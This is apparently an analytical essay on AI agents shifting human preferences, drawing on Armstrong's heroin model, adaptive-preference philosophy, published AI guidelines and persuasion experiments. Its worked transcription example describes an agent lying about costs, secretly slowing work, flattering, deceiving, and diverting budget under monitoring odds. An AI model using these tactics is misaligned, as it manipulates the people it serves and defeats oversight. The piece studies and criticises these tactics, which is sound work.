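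Armstrong and Mindermann later proved a general version of the point. They describe a person by a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's rationality and irrationality. With a suitable planner, any reward function fits any behaviour. A man who eats breakfast every day might like breakfast and plan well, hate it and always do the opposite of what he should, or care about nothing and act on reflex. They also show that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because absurd explanations like the last two are about as simple as the sensible one, or simpler. An agent therefore needs assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and it can't get all of them from observation.

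Their appendix also shows that a small doubt about which wants count can give the agent a reason to change someone's wants, because the agent gets to pick the new ones. Suppose leaving someone alone would score 0.5 by their original wants. The agent could instead give them a new want that it can satisfy completely, for a score of 1, while still scoring 0.48 by their original wants. If the agent thinks there is a 10% chance that the new want is the one that counts, changing the person is worth 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.48 = 0.532, which is more than 0.5. People who plan badly are at even greater risk, since the agent could serve even their original wants more efficiently by taking over their decisions.

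One commenter on Armstrong's post doubted that the person was irrational, since it is sensible to avoid heroin unless you are already addicted. Another replaced the heroin with a sock to give a case with the same formal structure where nobody does anything wrong. The agent gives someone a single sock, and they go looking for the other one.

### The missing constant

Jessica Taylor, the AI researcher whose conversation with Armstrong had prompted the post, raised a more technical objection in the comments on *Heroin model*. The function U(++,−) assigns a value of 2 to forcing heroin on the person and 1 to not forcing it. Subtracting 1,000 from the first number only gives a second function, with values of −998 and 1. The person never chooses whether the agent uses force, so nothing they do can distinguish the two functions. An agent that settles on the first function will use force and an agent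 that settles on the second won't, and which one it settles on depends on its starting beliefs. Taylor concluded that the model leaves the agent's behaviour undefined.

People can reveal the constant if they have some control over which situation they end up in. Suppose the agent can deliver heroin only when a gate is open, and the person can open or shut it. They will open the gate if they expect to be better off with heroin and shut it if they expect to be worse off. Taylor argued that if the person ignores the gate, they must judge the two situations to be about equally good, and an agent that interprets their behaviour correctly has no incentive to push them into either.

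Armstrong agreed that utility functions need some normalisation before they are compared. But he insisted that an agent with a compound function does choose whichever branch is easiest to satisfy, and he wondered whether a rule for comparing separate functions would also work for the branches. On his numbers, the zero-one rule produces a tie. U(++) runs from −2 to 2, so forcing heroin on someone who strongly wants it scores 1. U(−) runs from −1 to 1, so leaving alone someone who wants to avoid heroin also scores 1. The tie removes the incentive to use force but offers little protection, because the agent would choose force if it were even slightly easier.

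Armstrong also explained that he had given the forced branch the higher value because, in an earlier version of the model, the agent estimated how rewarding something was from how hard people tried to get it. Taylor asked why desperate seeking should show that heroin is very good, when it could equally show that going without is very bad. Armstrong conceded the point. For an addict in withdrawal, Taylor's interpretation is surely at least as plausible. A commenter on the same post imagined a drug that only cures its own withdrawal symptoms, and people would seek that drug just as hard.

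Taylor's remaining objection was to the phrase "easier to satisfy". To most people it suggests an AI that makes humans want something trivially true, such as for the speed of light to be above 100 metres per second, and the heroin model gives no reason to expect that. Addicts might even demand twice as much heroin as the agent can supply, which would make their preferences harder to satisfy. Armstrong replied that someone who has replaced their hopes for art and meaning with a single craving has become easier to satisfy. He saw heroin as only the first step, after which the agent could offer the addict another dose for agreeing that their true reward function was whatever the agent proposed. Taylor predicted that a precise version of this argument would fail because of the same undetermined constant.

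Taylor seems to be right about the model as Armstrong wrote it, but undefined behaviour can still be unsafe. A working agent has some number in every cell of the table, and any number that the person's behaviour doesn't determine will come from the designer's assumptions. The objection doesn't apply to the river agent because its designers had already chosen a scale, probably without noticing, when they counted a satisfied town as an equal success at 10 units of pollution and at 100.

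### Fanatics and yes-men

In another post, *Optimisation in manipulating humans*, Armstrong tried to use the arbitrary constants to detect manipulation. He considers an agent that will maximise any utility function $u$ as long as the human agrees to it. Its reward is

$$R = \sum_{u} A_u\, u,$$

where $A_u$ is 1 if the human agrees that the agent should maximise $u$, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the agent could reach a value of 6 on a person's love of painting, or 8 on a love of stamps. It would then like the person to become a stamp fanatic. Add 5 to the painting function, and the agent would rather have a painting fanatic, because it can now score 11.

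If the agent had no influence over what the person agreed to, adding 5 would not change its behaviour. So a tester could change the constants and check whether people end up with different values. If they do, the agent is probably steering them.

Armstrong then found a flaw in his own test. The agent could create a yes-man, someone who agrees to whatever it suggests, instead of a fanatic. It could then propose stamps under the first set of constants and painting under the second. The agent would create a yes-man under a wide range of constants, so the tester would see the same kind of person every time and find nothing suspicious.

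The yes-man case also makes Taylor's objection less reassuring. The constants determine which fanatic an agent would prefer, but a yes-man is useful to it under almost any constants. The exceptions are constants under which the person's existing preference already gives the agent its best score.

### Sour grapes and small mercies

A person who will agree to anything is also a problem for utilitarianism, as the social theorist Jon Elster realised long before anyone applied the idea to AI. *Sour Grapes* (Elster, 1983) starts from the fable of a hungry fox who can't reach some grapes and declares them sour. Elster calls a desire that has adjusted to what is available an adaptive preference. Richard Holton's preface to the 2016 edition gives two reasons why Elster thinks satisfying such desires isn't enough. If people could adapt without limit, anything we did would satisfy them, so aiming to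 satisfy them wouldn't help us choose what to do. The fox would also plainly have been better off with the grapes, however well he coped without them.

In the title chapter, reissued as *Sour grapes* (2016), Elster also argues that the fox's opinion of the grapes can't justify keeping them from him. The fox thinks they are sour only because he expects not to get them. A utilitarian who saw no harm in withholding the grapes because the fox thinks they are sour would be reasoning in a circle, since the withholding produced that opinion.

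LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* quotes the economist Amartya Sen on how hardship can teach people to be "realistic" and take pleasure in "small mercies". People who are hungry, ill and without shelter may then report that most of their desires are satisfied. If satisfaction is scored from 0 to 1, a hungry woman who wants only a little rice and gets it scores 1, while a well-fed student who achieves 60% of a grand ambition scores 0.6. A government that relied on these scores would help the student rather than the hungry woman.

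Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum propose judging people's lives by their capabilities, or what they are able to do and be. Course notes from Pomona College illustrate how this differs from judging by preferences with the example of a woman who believes that she needs less food than men do. A smaller ration may fully satisfy her preferences, but on a capability view she is mistaken about her needs. Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, accepts that her list of central capabilities includes things that many women have not wanted for themselves, but holds that some existing preferences are a bad basis for social policy.

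This position is risky because an official who can dismiss a poor woman's wishes as adaptive can dismiss anything she says, including her objections to the official. Part of Nussbaum's answer is that the goal is to give people a capability, not to make them use it. A woman who can get enough food may still choose to fast, but one who has learned not to want food she can't get doesn't have that choice. Nussbaum admits that this answer is incomplete, because her idea of choice includes a kind of critical reasoning that many people don't practise.

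### The case for wanting less

Some of the oldest advice on how to live recommends changing one's desires. The Stoic teacher Epictetus told his students to wish for things to happen as they do happen. In Buddhist teaching, craving is a cause of suffering, and satisfying a craving doesn't end the suffering because another craving soon follows. Neither tradition presents changing one's desires as settling for second best. Stoics hold that wealth and reputation are not truly good, so a person who stops wanting them has corrected an error and lost nothing of value.

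Sometimes people can be satisfied only if they want less or want something different. Someone who wants their youth back, for example, can't have it. Zinke imagines Ann and Ben planning a honeymoon for which they can afford only one destination. Ann prefers the mountains, Ben prefers the sea, and both want to travel together, so they can't both be satisfied unless at least one of them changes their preference. A friend who persuaded Ben to like the mountains would be helping them both.

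The fox doesn't qualify as a sage on these grounds. In an epigraph to *Sour grapes*, the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm says the fox's remark would be good Buddhism if it didn't rest on an illusion about the grapes. A Buddhist is supposed to see through the illusion of desire, while the fox has only told himself something false about the grapes. Holton adds that Stoics and Buddhists deliberately work to fit their desires to the world, whereas the fox's desire changes without his noticing. Still, La Fontaine ends his seventeenth-century retelling of the fable by asking whether the fox didn't do better than to complain.

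Sen and the Stoics can both be right, because they are answering different questions. A hungry woman may do well not to torment herself over meals she can't have, but her government would still be wrong to treat her calm as a reason not to feed her. What she may do with her own wants doesn't determine what other people may infer from those wants, or whether other people may change them.

### When someone else lowers the want

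An AI that talks people into wanting less is more like a neighbour with a ladder than like the fox or the sage. To avoid fetching the ladder, the neighbour tells the fox that grapes are usually sour. Zinke's principle is that we should change preferences only when we can't satisfy them. It would permit the fox to adapt, since he can't reach the grapes, but it would require the neighbour to fetch the ladder.

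The neighbour also chooses wants on a different basis. Stoics give up a desire because they conclude that its object isn't worth having or isn't within their control. The river agent tries to loosen the town's limit because cleaning is expensive, however good the residents' reasons for the limit are, so its choice of target isn't evidence that the want was foolish. People who give up their own wants also have to live with any mistake, while an agent that lowers someone else's wants keeps the savings even if lowering them was a mistake.

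Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better, even if she later begs for fast food. The assistant's training rewards her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries pleases her more than nagging her about vegetables. She ends up eating badly and truly content, though this outcome would have horrified her when she made the request. Derek Parfit gives a starker example, in which a man injects someone with an addictive drug and then supplies it every morning.

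*Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (Colburn, 2011) offers one reason to think it matters that the assistant caused the change, even if Alice is content. Colburn finds that Elster never clearly separates sour grapes from the deliberate shaping of one's own character. Consciousness can't be what distinguishes them, because hunger and sleepiness arise unconsciously without threatening anyone's autonomy. Nor is it enough that a change serves the person's higher-order desires, because those can be suspect too. For example, a wife raised to be obedient might want to lose her reluctance to wash the dishes.

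Colburn's alternative is covert influence, which explains a preference only as long as the person doesn't know about it. He takes an example from the philosopher Roger Crisp, in which a cinema flashes single-frame advertisements for ice cream during a film. The audience come out wanting ice cream and believing they want it for the taste. Those who learn about the trick may still want some, but without another reason, the desire will feel like an unwelcome craving. The fox is in a similar position, because if he admitted to himself that he dislikes the grapes because he can't reach them, that would no longer work as his reason.

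Suppose the residents knew that the river campaign existed because persuading them was cheaper than cleaning. If they would then refuse to accept 100 units, the influence was covert in Colburn's sense, and they did not decide the matter for themselves. If they would still accept 100 units, perhaps because they would rather spend the money on a school, it is much harder to say that they have lost anything.

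The size of a preference change doesn't determine whether it is a loss. Kanwal and Tran propose to limit how far and how fast a system may move people's preferences, compared with how they would have developed under some baseline. They regard preference change as natural and worry mainly about large or rapid shifts that a system drives, especially those that leave people worse off. But Diana's preferences change as much as Bob's, so a limit strict enough to protect him would also keep her on the sofa. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026), which builds on Sen and Nussbaum, considers whether people still have real options afterwards, understand the consequences, can refuse or leave, and can still revise their aims. Diana might meet these conditions while Bob does not.

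A selfish motive does not by itself make a change in someone's preferences harmful. Parents who want a quiet afternoon may teach a child to love reading, and the child is no worse off for their motive. But we can judge that case only because we have independent reasons to think reading is good for children. When an agent gains by lowering people's wants, we can't treat their later contentment as evidence that the change was good for them, because the agent would have tried to produce that contentment either way.

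## Honest counter-offers, bargaining and manipulation

Ruth is preparing a local history exhibition. She asks an AI agent to transcribe 600 handwritten letters by Friday and gives it a budget of $1,000. On Monday the agent goes through the scans and finds 60 letters too water-stained to read. Better scans would solve this, but the record office can't supply them until the following Wednesday. For the other 540 letters, the agent can make three passes over each, which costs $900 and gets nearly every word right, or a single pass, which costs $300 and gets about one word in fifty wrong.

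Ruth's request has to change, and so far only the agent knows it. Her contentment on Friday won't show whether the agent treated her fairly, so we have to look at how it got her to ask for less.

### Agreeing on what counts as done

The agent can report that it can't read 60 of the letters from these scans. That is fine if the report is true and the agent has really tried. But it should claim no more than it knows, because a specialist in old handwriting might manage a few of the stained pages. The agent can also state accurately what each option would require and let Ruth decide how much accuracy she needs. Or it can propose an alternative, such as 540 letters by Friday and the last 60 the week after.

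People settle the terms of work this way all the time. In *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986), the computer scientist Terry Winograd and the former Chilean minister Fernando Flores called the pattern a "conversation for action". A customer makes a request. The performer can promise to meet it, decline, or make a counter-offer, and the customer can accept the counter-offer, reply with another or withdraw the request. Through these exchanges, the two agree on conditions of satisfaction. The performer later reports that the work is finished, and the conversation closes when the customer declares they are satisfied.

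Ruth's closing declaration depends on what she will accept at the time, so an agent that aims for the declaration rather than the agreed conditions can get it by changing what she will accept. The earlier moves give her some protection. If she and the agent settled on 540 letters on Monday, the agent has to reopen the conversation and tell her why if it wants to deliver fewer on Thursday.

### When no plan reaches the goal

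Researchers in AI planning, which looks for sequences of actions that lead to a goal, have studied the same situation formally. A goal is reachable if some sequence of available actions leads from the starting situation to one in which every part of the goal is true. Older planners that found no such sequence reported failure. *Coming Up with Good Excuses* (Göbelbecker et al., 2010) describes a planner that instead looks for a small change to the starting situation that would make a plan possible. For Ruth, such an "excuse" would be that the agent could finish if it had better scans by Thursday. Over-subscription planning changes the goal instead of the starting situation. When there isn't enough time or fuel for everything, the planner picks the most valuable set of goals it can achieve together.

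An honest counter-offer can follow the same principle and propose the reachable goal closest to the original one:

$$G^{*} = \arg\min_{G'} \; d(G, G') \quad \text{such that } G' \text{ is reachable from } I.$$

Here $d$ measures how far a proposed goal $G'$ departs from the request, and it has to reflect what matters to Ruth. Leaving out 60 letters and delivering them late may both look like small changes, but if the exhibition opens on Saturday and closes on Sunday, a late transcript is useless to her. An agent that doesn't know this should offer her both options.

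An agent judged only by Ruth's acceptance, with its own costs counted against it, has a different problem to solve:

$$\min_{G'} \; c(G') \quad \text{such that Ruth comes to accept } G'.$$

Suppose the display cases hold only 45 letters. A single pass over those 45 costs $25, so the agent saves $875 if it can persuade Ruth to want only that. The suggestion may be a good one, since Ruth might never have thought about what visitors can see. But the agent would have had the same incentive to make it even if she needed every letter for a book.

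Banning all such proposals would avoid this risk but would have serious drawbacks. The agent would have to stop work without explanation or promise a Friday delivery that it knows it can't make. It might also fill in the stained pages with guesses.

### Getting the request down by other means

Suppose the agent lies to Ruth, saying that 200 letters are illegible or that careful work would cost $2,000. She would then be deciding based on a false price. Padding an honest estimate is less clear-cut. If the agent expects the job to cost between $700 and $1,100 and quotes only the higher figure, it could defend that quote. Builders do this to protect themselves against surprises, and customers who collect several quotes know how to allow for it. Ruth has only one quote and no easy way to check it, so the agent should give her the range.

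The agent can also withhold effort. It works at a fraction of its normal speed, has 80 letters ready by Wednesday evening, and reports that at this rate it will finish about 150 by Friday. It then asks whether the 45 for the display cases would be enough. Everything it has told her is accurate, but she assumes the handwriting has to take this long, when the agent has slowed down to get her to ask for less. If the agent announced that it would speed up once she lowered her request, it would be pressuring her by withholding work that she is entitled to, instead of misleading her.

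Framing and flattery can also work without false statements. The agent might remark that someone with Ruth's eye for a story hardly needs more than the best 45. She may have a good eye, but the remark gives her no information about the other letters. It works because she would like to deserve the compliment. Some framing is unavoidable, since the agent has to order and name the options somehow. The agent is at fault when it chooses the order and the words because they will lead Ruth to ask for less.

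Finally, the agent can deceive Ruth by telling her that the remaining letters repeat what is in the first 45. She then gives up the rest because of a false belief. Inventing text for the stained letters and reporting the job complete is also deception, but it fails to give her what she wants without changing what that is.

### What makes influence manipulative

Most people would say the compliment about Ruth's eye for a story manipulates her, but they might disagree about why. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) compares existing definitions and finds that they draw on four elements: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

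A system has an incentive to influence someone if doing so raises its reward in training. Ruth's agent has one if its reward depends on her approval and on saving computing time. But it could also flatter her without that incentive. Language models learn from human writing, which contains plenty of sales talk, and the agent may be imitating a contractor who wants less work. A system may also have an incentive and never act on it, for example because its training was too short.

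Intent separates planned influence from accidents. In the 2023 paper, Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective, whether or not it has a mind. Hal Ashton, one of the paper's authors, has proposed a more detailed test, which requires that the system had alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause that result, and benefits from it. An agent that slows down to be let off 495 letters meets all four conditions. Foresight is hard to prove, though, because a language model's picture of the world isn't stored in a form an inspector can read. It may be easier to watch whether the system adapts. If flattery fails and the agent next tries the story about repeated letters, it is pursuing the same result by a different method, which looks like planning.

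Influence is covert to the extent that a person doesn't know how a system is trying to change them. Daniel Susser and colleagues treat this as the main difference between manipulation and persuasion, since people can't consent to influence they don't know about and may fail to resist it. Covertness is hard to measure, because asking Ruth whether the agent was trying to talk her down may prompt her to say yes, and the designers may not know what the agent was doing.

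Requiring harm would leave out cases that many people find manipulative. If the exhibition goes well with 45 letters and Ruth is glad of the $875, the flattery may have done her no harm on balance. Making organ donation the default on a form raises registrations through inertia, and many people welcome the result. If bypassing someone's judgement counts as a harm in itself, nearly all manipulation is harmful by definition and the requirement rules out very little. A definition by Kenton and colleagues, based on bypassed deliberation, faulty mental states and repercussions, has the opposite problem. They acknowledge that it might classify a story that plays on the reader's emotions as manipulation.

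The philosopher Robert Noggle identifies three common accounts of manipulation, which treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. If manipulation means influencing people by deceiving them or bypassing their judgement, the flattery and the story about repeated letters both qualify. An openly announced slowdown does not, because Ruth knows what is going on. It can still be wrong, as extortion is even when nobody is fooled.

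Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, start from the person's own views about change. They use two kinds of preference to distinguish between preference change in general, permissible preference change and manipulation. Meta-preferences are about which preferences to have, and preference-change preferences are about how one comes to have them. Ruth might want to be less of a perfectionist and still object to an agent using compliments to change her.

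This approach explains why the same obstacle can be welcome in one case and manipulative in another. Behavioural scientists call friction "sludge" when it serves the designer at the user's expense, such as a long form Ruth must complete if she insists on all 540 letters. But people sometimes ask for friction. OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, includes the example of a user who has asked the model to stop them ordering sweets on impulse. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* reports that when the user later asks for a chocolate cake, the model should check once and place the order if they confirm.

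Franklin and colleagues also warn against assuming that people's calmest preferences are their truest. Someone may feel that their real preferences emerge in emotional moments, so counting only considered preferences already takes a side. If a letter from a dying soldier moves Ruth to say she wants every page transcribed, the agent shouldn't wait for the feeling to pass. Higher-order preferences don't settle everything, though. Many people have never thought about how they would like to be persuaded, and Franklin and colleagues say that a weak higher-order preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary one. An agent could also change the higher-order preferences first, as Zinke's preference adjustment machine does.

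In her essays on "the value change problem" (2023), Nora Ammann focuses instead on the process of change, and considers a change in values legitimate to the extent that the person can still steer and correct it. A favourable case is what the philosopher Agnes Callard calls aspiration, as when someone takes a class to learn to love music they don't yet care for. They can't fully foresee what they will value at the end, but they direct the effort and can leave. On this view, an agent could wrong Ruth without hiding anything if it raised the 45-letter plan so often that she gave in from fatigue.

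### Testing a proposal

These definitions suggest three questions about any proposal. Would the agent have made it if it gained nothing from the easier task? Would Ruth accept it if she knew the agent's reason for making it? Can she refuse without the agent punishing her? The table gives plausible answers for an agent that took each step as described above.

| What the agent does | Would do it with nothing to gain | Ruth would accept, knowing why | Refusal carries no penalty |
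|---|---|---|---|
| Reports that it can't read 60 letters | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| States the true costs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Proposes 540 letters now and 60 later | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Claims that careful work costs $2,000 | No | No | Yes |
| Works slowly until she asks for less | No | No | No |
| Flatters her into wanting only 45 | Probably not | Probably not | Yes |
| Says the other letters are repeats | No | No | Yes |

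A tester could check directly whether the agent recommends a plan for its own gain by running it many times on the same request, keeping Ruth's prices fixed and varying only whether extra work lowers the agent's score. Suppose it recommends the 45-letter plan in 70% of runs when extra work lowers its score and in 20% when it doesn't. The difference of 50 percentage points comes from the score penalty. Ruth's prices have to stay fixed because recommending a cheaper option to save her money is part of the agent's job.

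A proposal isn't bad just because the agent gains from it. It's fine to teach a child to love reading, even if you also want a quiet afternoon. A proposal that saves the agent no work can still be manipulative, since an agent might deceive Ruth because it had decided that a smaller exhibition would be good for her. The comparison is most useful for catching selective honesty. An agent that mentions every true reason for wanting less and none for wanting more can pass any check of its individual statements, but the pattern shows up over many runs.

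We can apply Colburn's account of covert influence to a single proposal by asking whether Ruth would still accept it if she knew the reason for it. Flattery usually fails this test, because a compliment would no longer sway her once she learned that its purpose was to save $875. But if weeks of conversation have turned her into one of Armstrong's yes-men, she will accept anything regardless of what she knows, so it is safer to consider what she would have said on Monday.

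A penalty is something the agent adds when its offer is refused, such as slower work, a long form or a sulky tone. If Ruth refuses the offer of 540 letters, she still won't get all 600 by Friday, but that is because of the water stains. The philosopher Robert Nozick similarly distinguished offers from threats by whether a proposal makes someone better or worse off than they would have been in the normal course of events. For a service agent, the normal course is its honest best effort. A lie about the price can pass the penalty test, since Ruth is still free to refuse. So a proposal needs to pass more than one of the tests, and even one that passes all three could be a mistake.

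### Trading with an AI that has its own aims

A human transcriber may refuse to start until Ruth raises her offer, and few people would object, because transcribers own their labour and have rent to pay. The agent, by contrast, limits its effort because its designers gave it an objective meant to make it work efficiently for people like Ruth. If it withholds effort to get better terms, it uses a rule meant to save her money as a reason to give her less.

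This is true even when the AI is serving a good cause. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* describes benefiting humanity as the company's goal, but one it does not want its models to pursue autonomously. If they did, Ruth's agent might slow down because it thought her money should go to malaria nets.

But training may produce an agent with its own aims, even if no one intended it. Suppose the agent wants computing time for a private project and can secretly divert $100 of Ruth's budget. If she has a 50% chance of catching it and recovering the money, it can expect to gain $50. Ruth can expect to lose $50, plus the $40 she spends on checks. An open allowance of between $50 and $90 would leave both of them better off. If she has a 90% chance of catching it, the agent can expect to gain only $10, and any allowance between $10 and $50 would work. Better monitoring therefore makes theft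 harder and lowers the allowance needed for an honest deal.

In such a trade, Ruth gives something in return for the letters she wants, and she still wants them afterward. The agent reveals its goal and leaves her preferences alone. This differs from a counter-offer, which concerns what Ruth is asking for, and from flattery, which is meant to change what she is asking for.

The arithmetic leaves out several difficulties. Ruth saves the cost of the checks only if she can trust the agent without them, and an unchecked agent can take the allowance and still divert money. The agent has to admit its aim before it can negotiate, and its developers may respond by retraining it, so it needs some reason to believe their promises. It may not have stable aims to bargain over. A general policy of paying misaligned agents could also reward misalignment, or encourage agents to invent aims and threats to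 get paid. Demanding an allowance in exchange for not ruining the letters is extortion, but in practice an agent could make it sound much like a trade of disclosure for an allowance.

### What developers tell their models

Clubic describes an example from OpenAI's revised Model Spec of 29 October 2026 in which a user tells ChatGPT to get a $150 flight change fee waived by any means. Customer service explains that only bereaved travellers qualify for a waiver. The model must not invent a death in the family, and it must admit that it failed and ask whether the user is willing to pay.

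Anthropic gives its Claude models similar guidance in the constitution it published in January 2026. Claude may report that it sees no way to do a task as specified, which Anthropic considers much better than bypassing a safeguard. Anthropic also considers it dishonest to deliver a watered-down result while pretending otherwise, which would cover a secret slowdown on Ruth's letters. Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, from September 2026, is stricter about failure. A model must fail a task if completing it would break one of the code's rules, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else*. Expansión's *Microsoft pone límite a sus futuros modelos de IA* (2026) reports that, under the draft, models should have no goals apart from those of users, operators and the code, and must not hide or misstate their capabilities. Exaggerating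 the difficulty of the letters would therefore break the code. However, an AI that did acquire its own goals would have good reason to hide them from a developer that forbids them.

OpenAI's Model Spec, as quoted in thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, warns against models that follow instructions only literally or chase immediate approval, and also against models that privately decide what someone "really" wants. The model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it must not treat "its prediction of what the user might eventually decide" as a decision already made. Ruth's agent could ask whether she needs every letter, but it couldn't drop 495 of them just because it expected her to agree. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that when the model relies on what it remembers about a user's priorities, for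 example in comparing job offers, it should make those assumptions visible and let the user correct them. OpenAI also rules out pushing a paid plan on someone who has said they are short of money and whose needs are modest.

Anthropic's guidance comes closest to a test an agent could apply to itself. Claude should change people's minds only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments, and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant. If it is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, or expects the person would be upset to discover, it should treat that as a warning sign of manipulation. This test works well against flattery, but less well if training has left the agent comfortable disclosing things that Ruth would mind.

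Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) reports that Microsoft lists "harmful manipulation at scale" among the things its models must never assist with. Talking one woman out of 495 letters is not manipulation at scale, so the code's less absolute rules would have to protect her. Microsoft plans to test 15 basic behaviours, including support for human autonomy, and some test scenarios check whether a model avoids false reassurance, according to InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026). The company acknowledges that these behaviours can conflict and that nobody has settled how to measure human wellbeing.

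These documents describe what the companies are aiming for. Microsoft has not yet trained any model on its draft, and OpenAI concedes that its current models don't fully follow the new Spec, as CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports. thezvi's main new criticism is that several principles already settle many of the Spec's added examples, so they teach little about difficult cases. It is easy to judge an agent that invents a death to avoid a fee, but much harder to judge one that gives Ruth a true and sensible reason to want fewer letters when its motive is to have less work.

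One of Microsoft's rules resembles the agreement in a conversation for action. A model working autonomously must have an agreed completion condition and needs new authorisation to continue past it. If Ruth and the agent agree on 540 letters, the task is finished when all 540 are done. The rule wouldn't help her if the agent had talked her down to 45 before they agreed.

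## Evidence that AI systems shift what people want

An AI agent can talk Ruth down to 45 letters only if conversation can change what someone in her position asks for. Researchers have repeatedly tested whether AI systems can change people's requests this way, and whether training on people's approval teaches them to do it. It is harder to detect a system lowering a preference in order to meet it. If Ruth wanted 540 letters on Monday and approves 45 on Friday, the system may have lowered her preference, but several other changes would look the same from outside.

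| What has changed | Why she approves 45 letters | How a researcher could tell |
|---|---|---|
| Her beliefs | She thinks the others are repeats | Show her the others and ask again |
| Her mood | She is tired of discussing it | Ask again after a week |
| Only her rating | She likes the agent and doesn't want to mark it down | Offer her the rest at no cost, and she accepts |
| Her preference | She knows what is in the others and no longer wants them | Offer her the rest at no cost, and she declines |

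Most persuasion experiments ask people how much they agree with a policy. The answers depend on both beliefs about what the policy would do and preferences about what should happen, so a change in the answers could come from either.

### Persuasion in open conversation

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people 8.3 points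 further than the control chat did, and the AI models moved people 4.6 points further than that.

The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from how much information it can supply. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited an AI to human length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The total number of claims was a better predictor of how much people's views changed than the number of accurate claims. Participants' sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of the partner's information was wrong.

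This suggests that the conversations worked largely by changing people's beliefs. An agent with a motive to shrink Ruth's task could give her true reasons to want fewer letters, and do so faster than she could think of reasons to want more.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether AI could get people to donate money, because people can change a survey answer without giving anything up. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) likewise reports sizable effects on political behaviour.

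These effects fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to the model GPT-4o remained after one month. A temporary effect could still be enough for an agent that only needs Ruth's approval on Friday.

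One result suggests that wants may be easier to lower than to raise. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, researchers told an AI to either strengthen or weaken participants' stated views. The conversations reduced people's confidence in their views for up to 21 days, but there was no evidence that they could increase it. If this holds outside politics, an agent trying to get people to ask for less has an advantage, because it only has to make them less sure of what they asked for.

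### Slow and hidden influence

The conversations in these experiments were short, and most were openly about the issue. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a slower method in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, the first group used a chatbot that secretly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second group used an unmodified chatbot. The third used the unmodified chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

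Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The one open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. Velez and colleagues infer that survey experiments probably overstate the threat AI persuasion poses to democracy, because a chatbot can't force people into an openly persuasive conversation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, similarly finds no evidence of AI persuasion outside experiments, even though every political campaign and intelligence agency can now use highly persuasive models.

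The result is good evidence that a chatbot can't persuade people much by slipping occasional arguments into conversations about other things. It is weaker evidence about the effect of concealment, because the covert chatbot both hid its aim and had to wait for the policy to come up, whereas the open conversation was about the policy throughout. The covert chatbot's small effect may have come from concealment or from having fewer chances to argue.

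Ruth brings up the letters herself and expects the agent's advice about them, so the agent doesn't have to wait for the subject to come up. It can argue openly for 45 letters and hide only its reason for doing so, which would still be covert influence in Colburn's sense. That conversation would be closer to the one that moved people by 21 points than to the one that moved them by 1 point. But Ruth probably knows more about her exhibition than most people know about economic policy. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI's lead over human persuaders was slightly smaller among people who already knew more about the issue (5.4 points rather than 7.0).

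It is less clear whether models influence people without being told to. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models moved people's views when explicitly instructed to argue for a side, but had no detectable effect in ordinary informational conversations. But in *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations, every version of the AI shifted opinions compared with a control group, including versions without instructions to persuade. The largest shift was about one point on a scale from −5 to 5. The studies differ in too many ways to say which result is more typical.

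### Recommenders that shape their audience

The evidence so far doesn't show whether training would reward a system for changing people. Researchers first looked for such a reward in recommender systems. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) focused on the incentive to shift users' preferences "so they are easier to satisfy". Some tastes are easier to satisfy because more content is available for them. Strong tastes can also bring the system more reward than mild ones because they lead to more engagement.

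The researchers simulated users whose tastes changed with what they watched. At step $t$, a list of numbers $u_t$ represents the user's tastes and a list $x_t$ represents the item the user chooses. The item's value to the user is $x_t^\top u_t$, which is calculated by multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The researchers then compared recommenders trained by reinforcement learning to maximise long-run engagement with short-sighted ones that served only current tastes.

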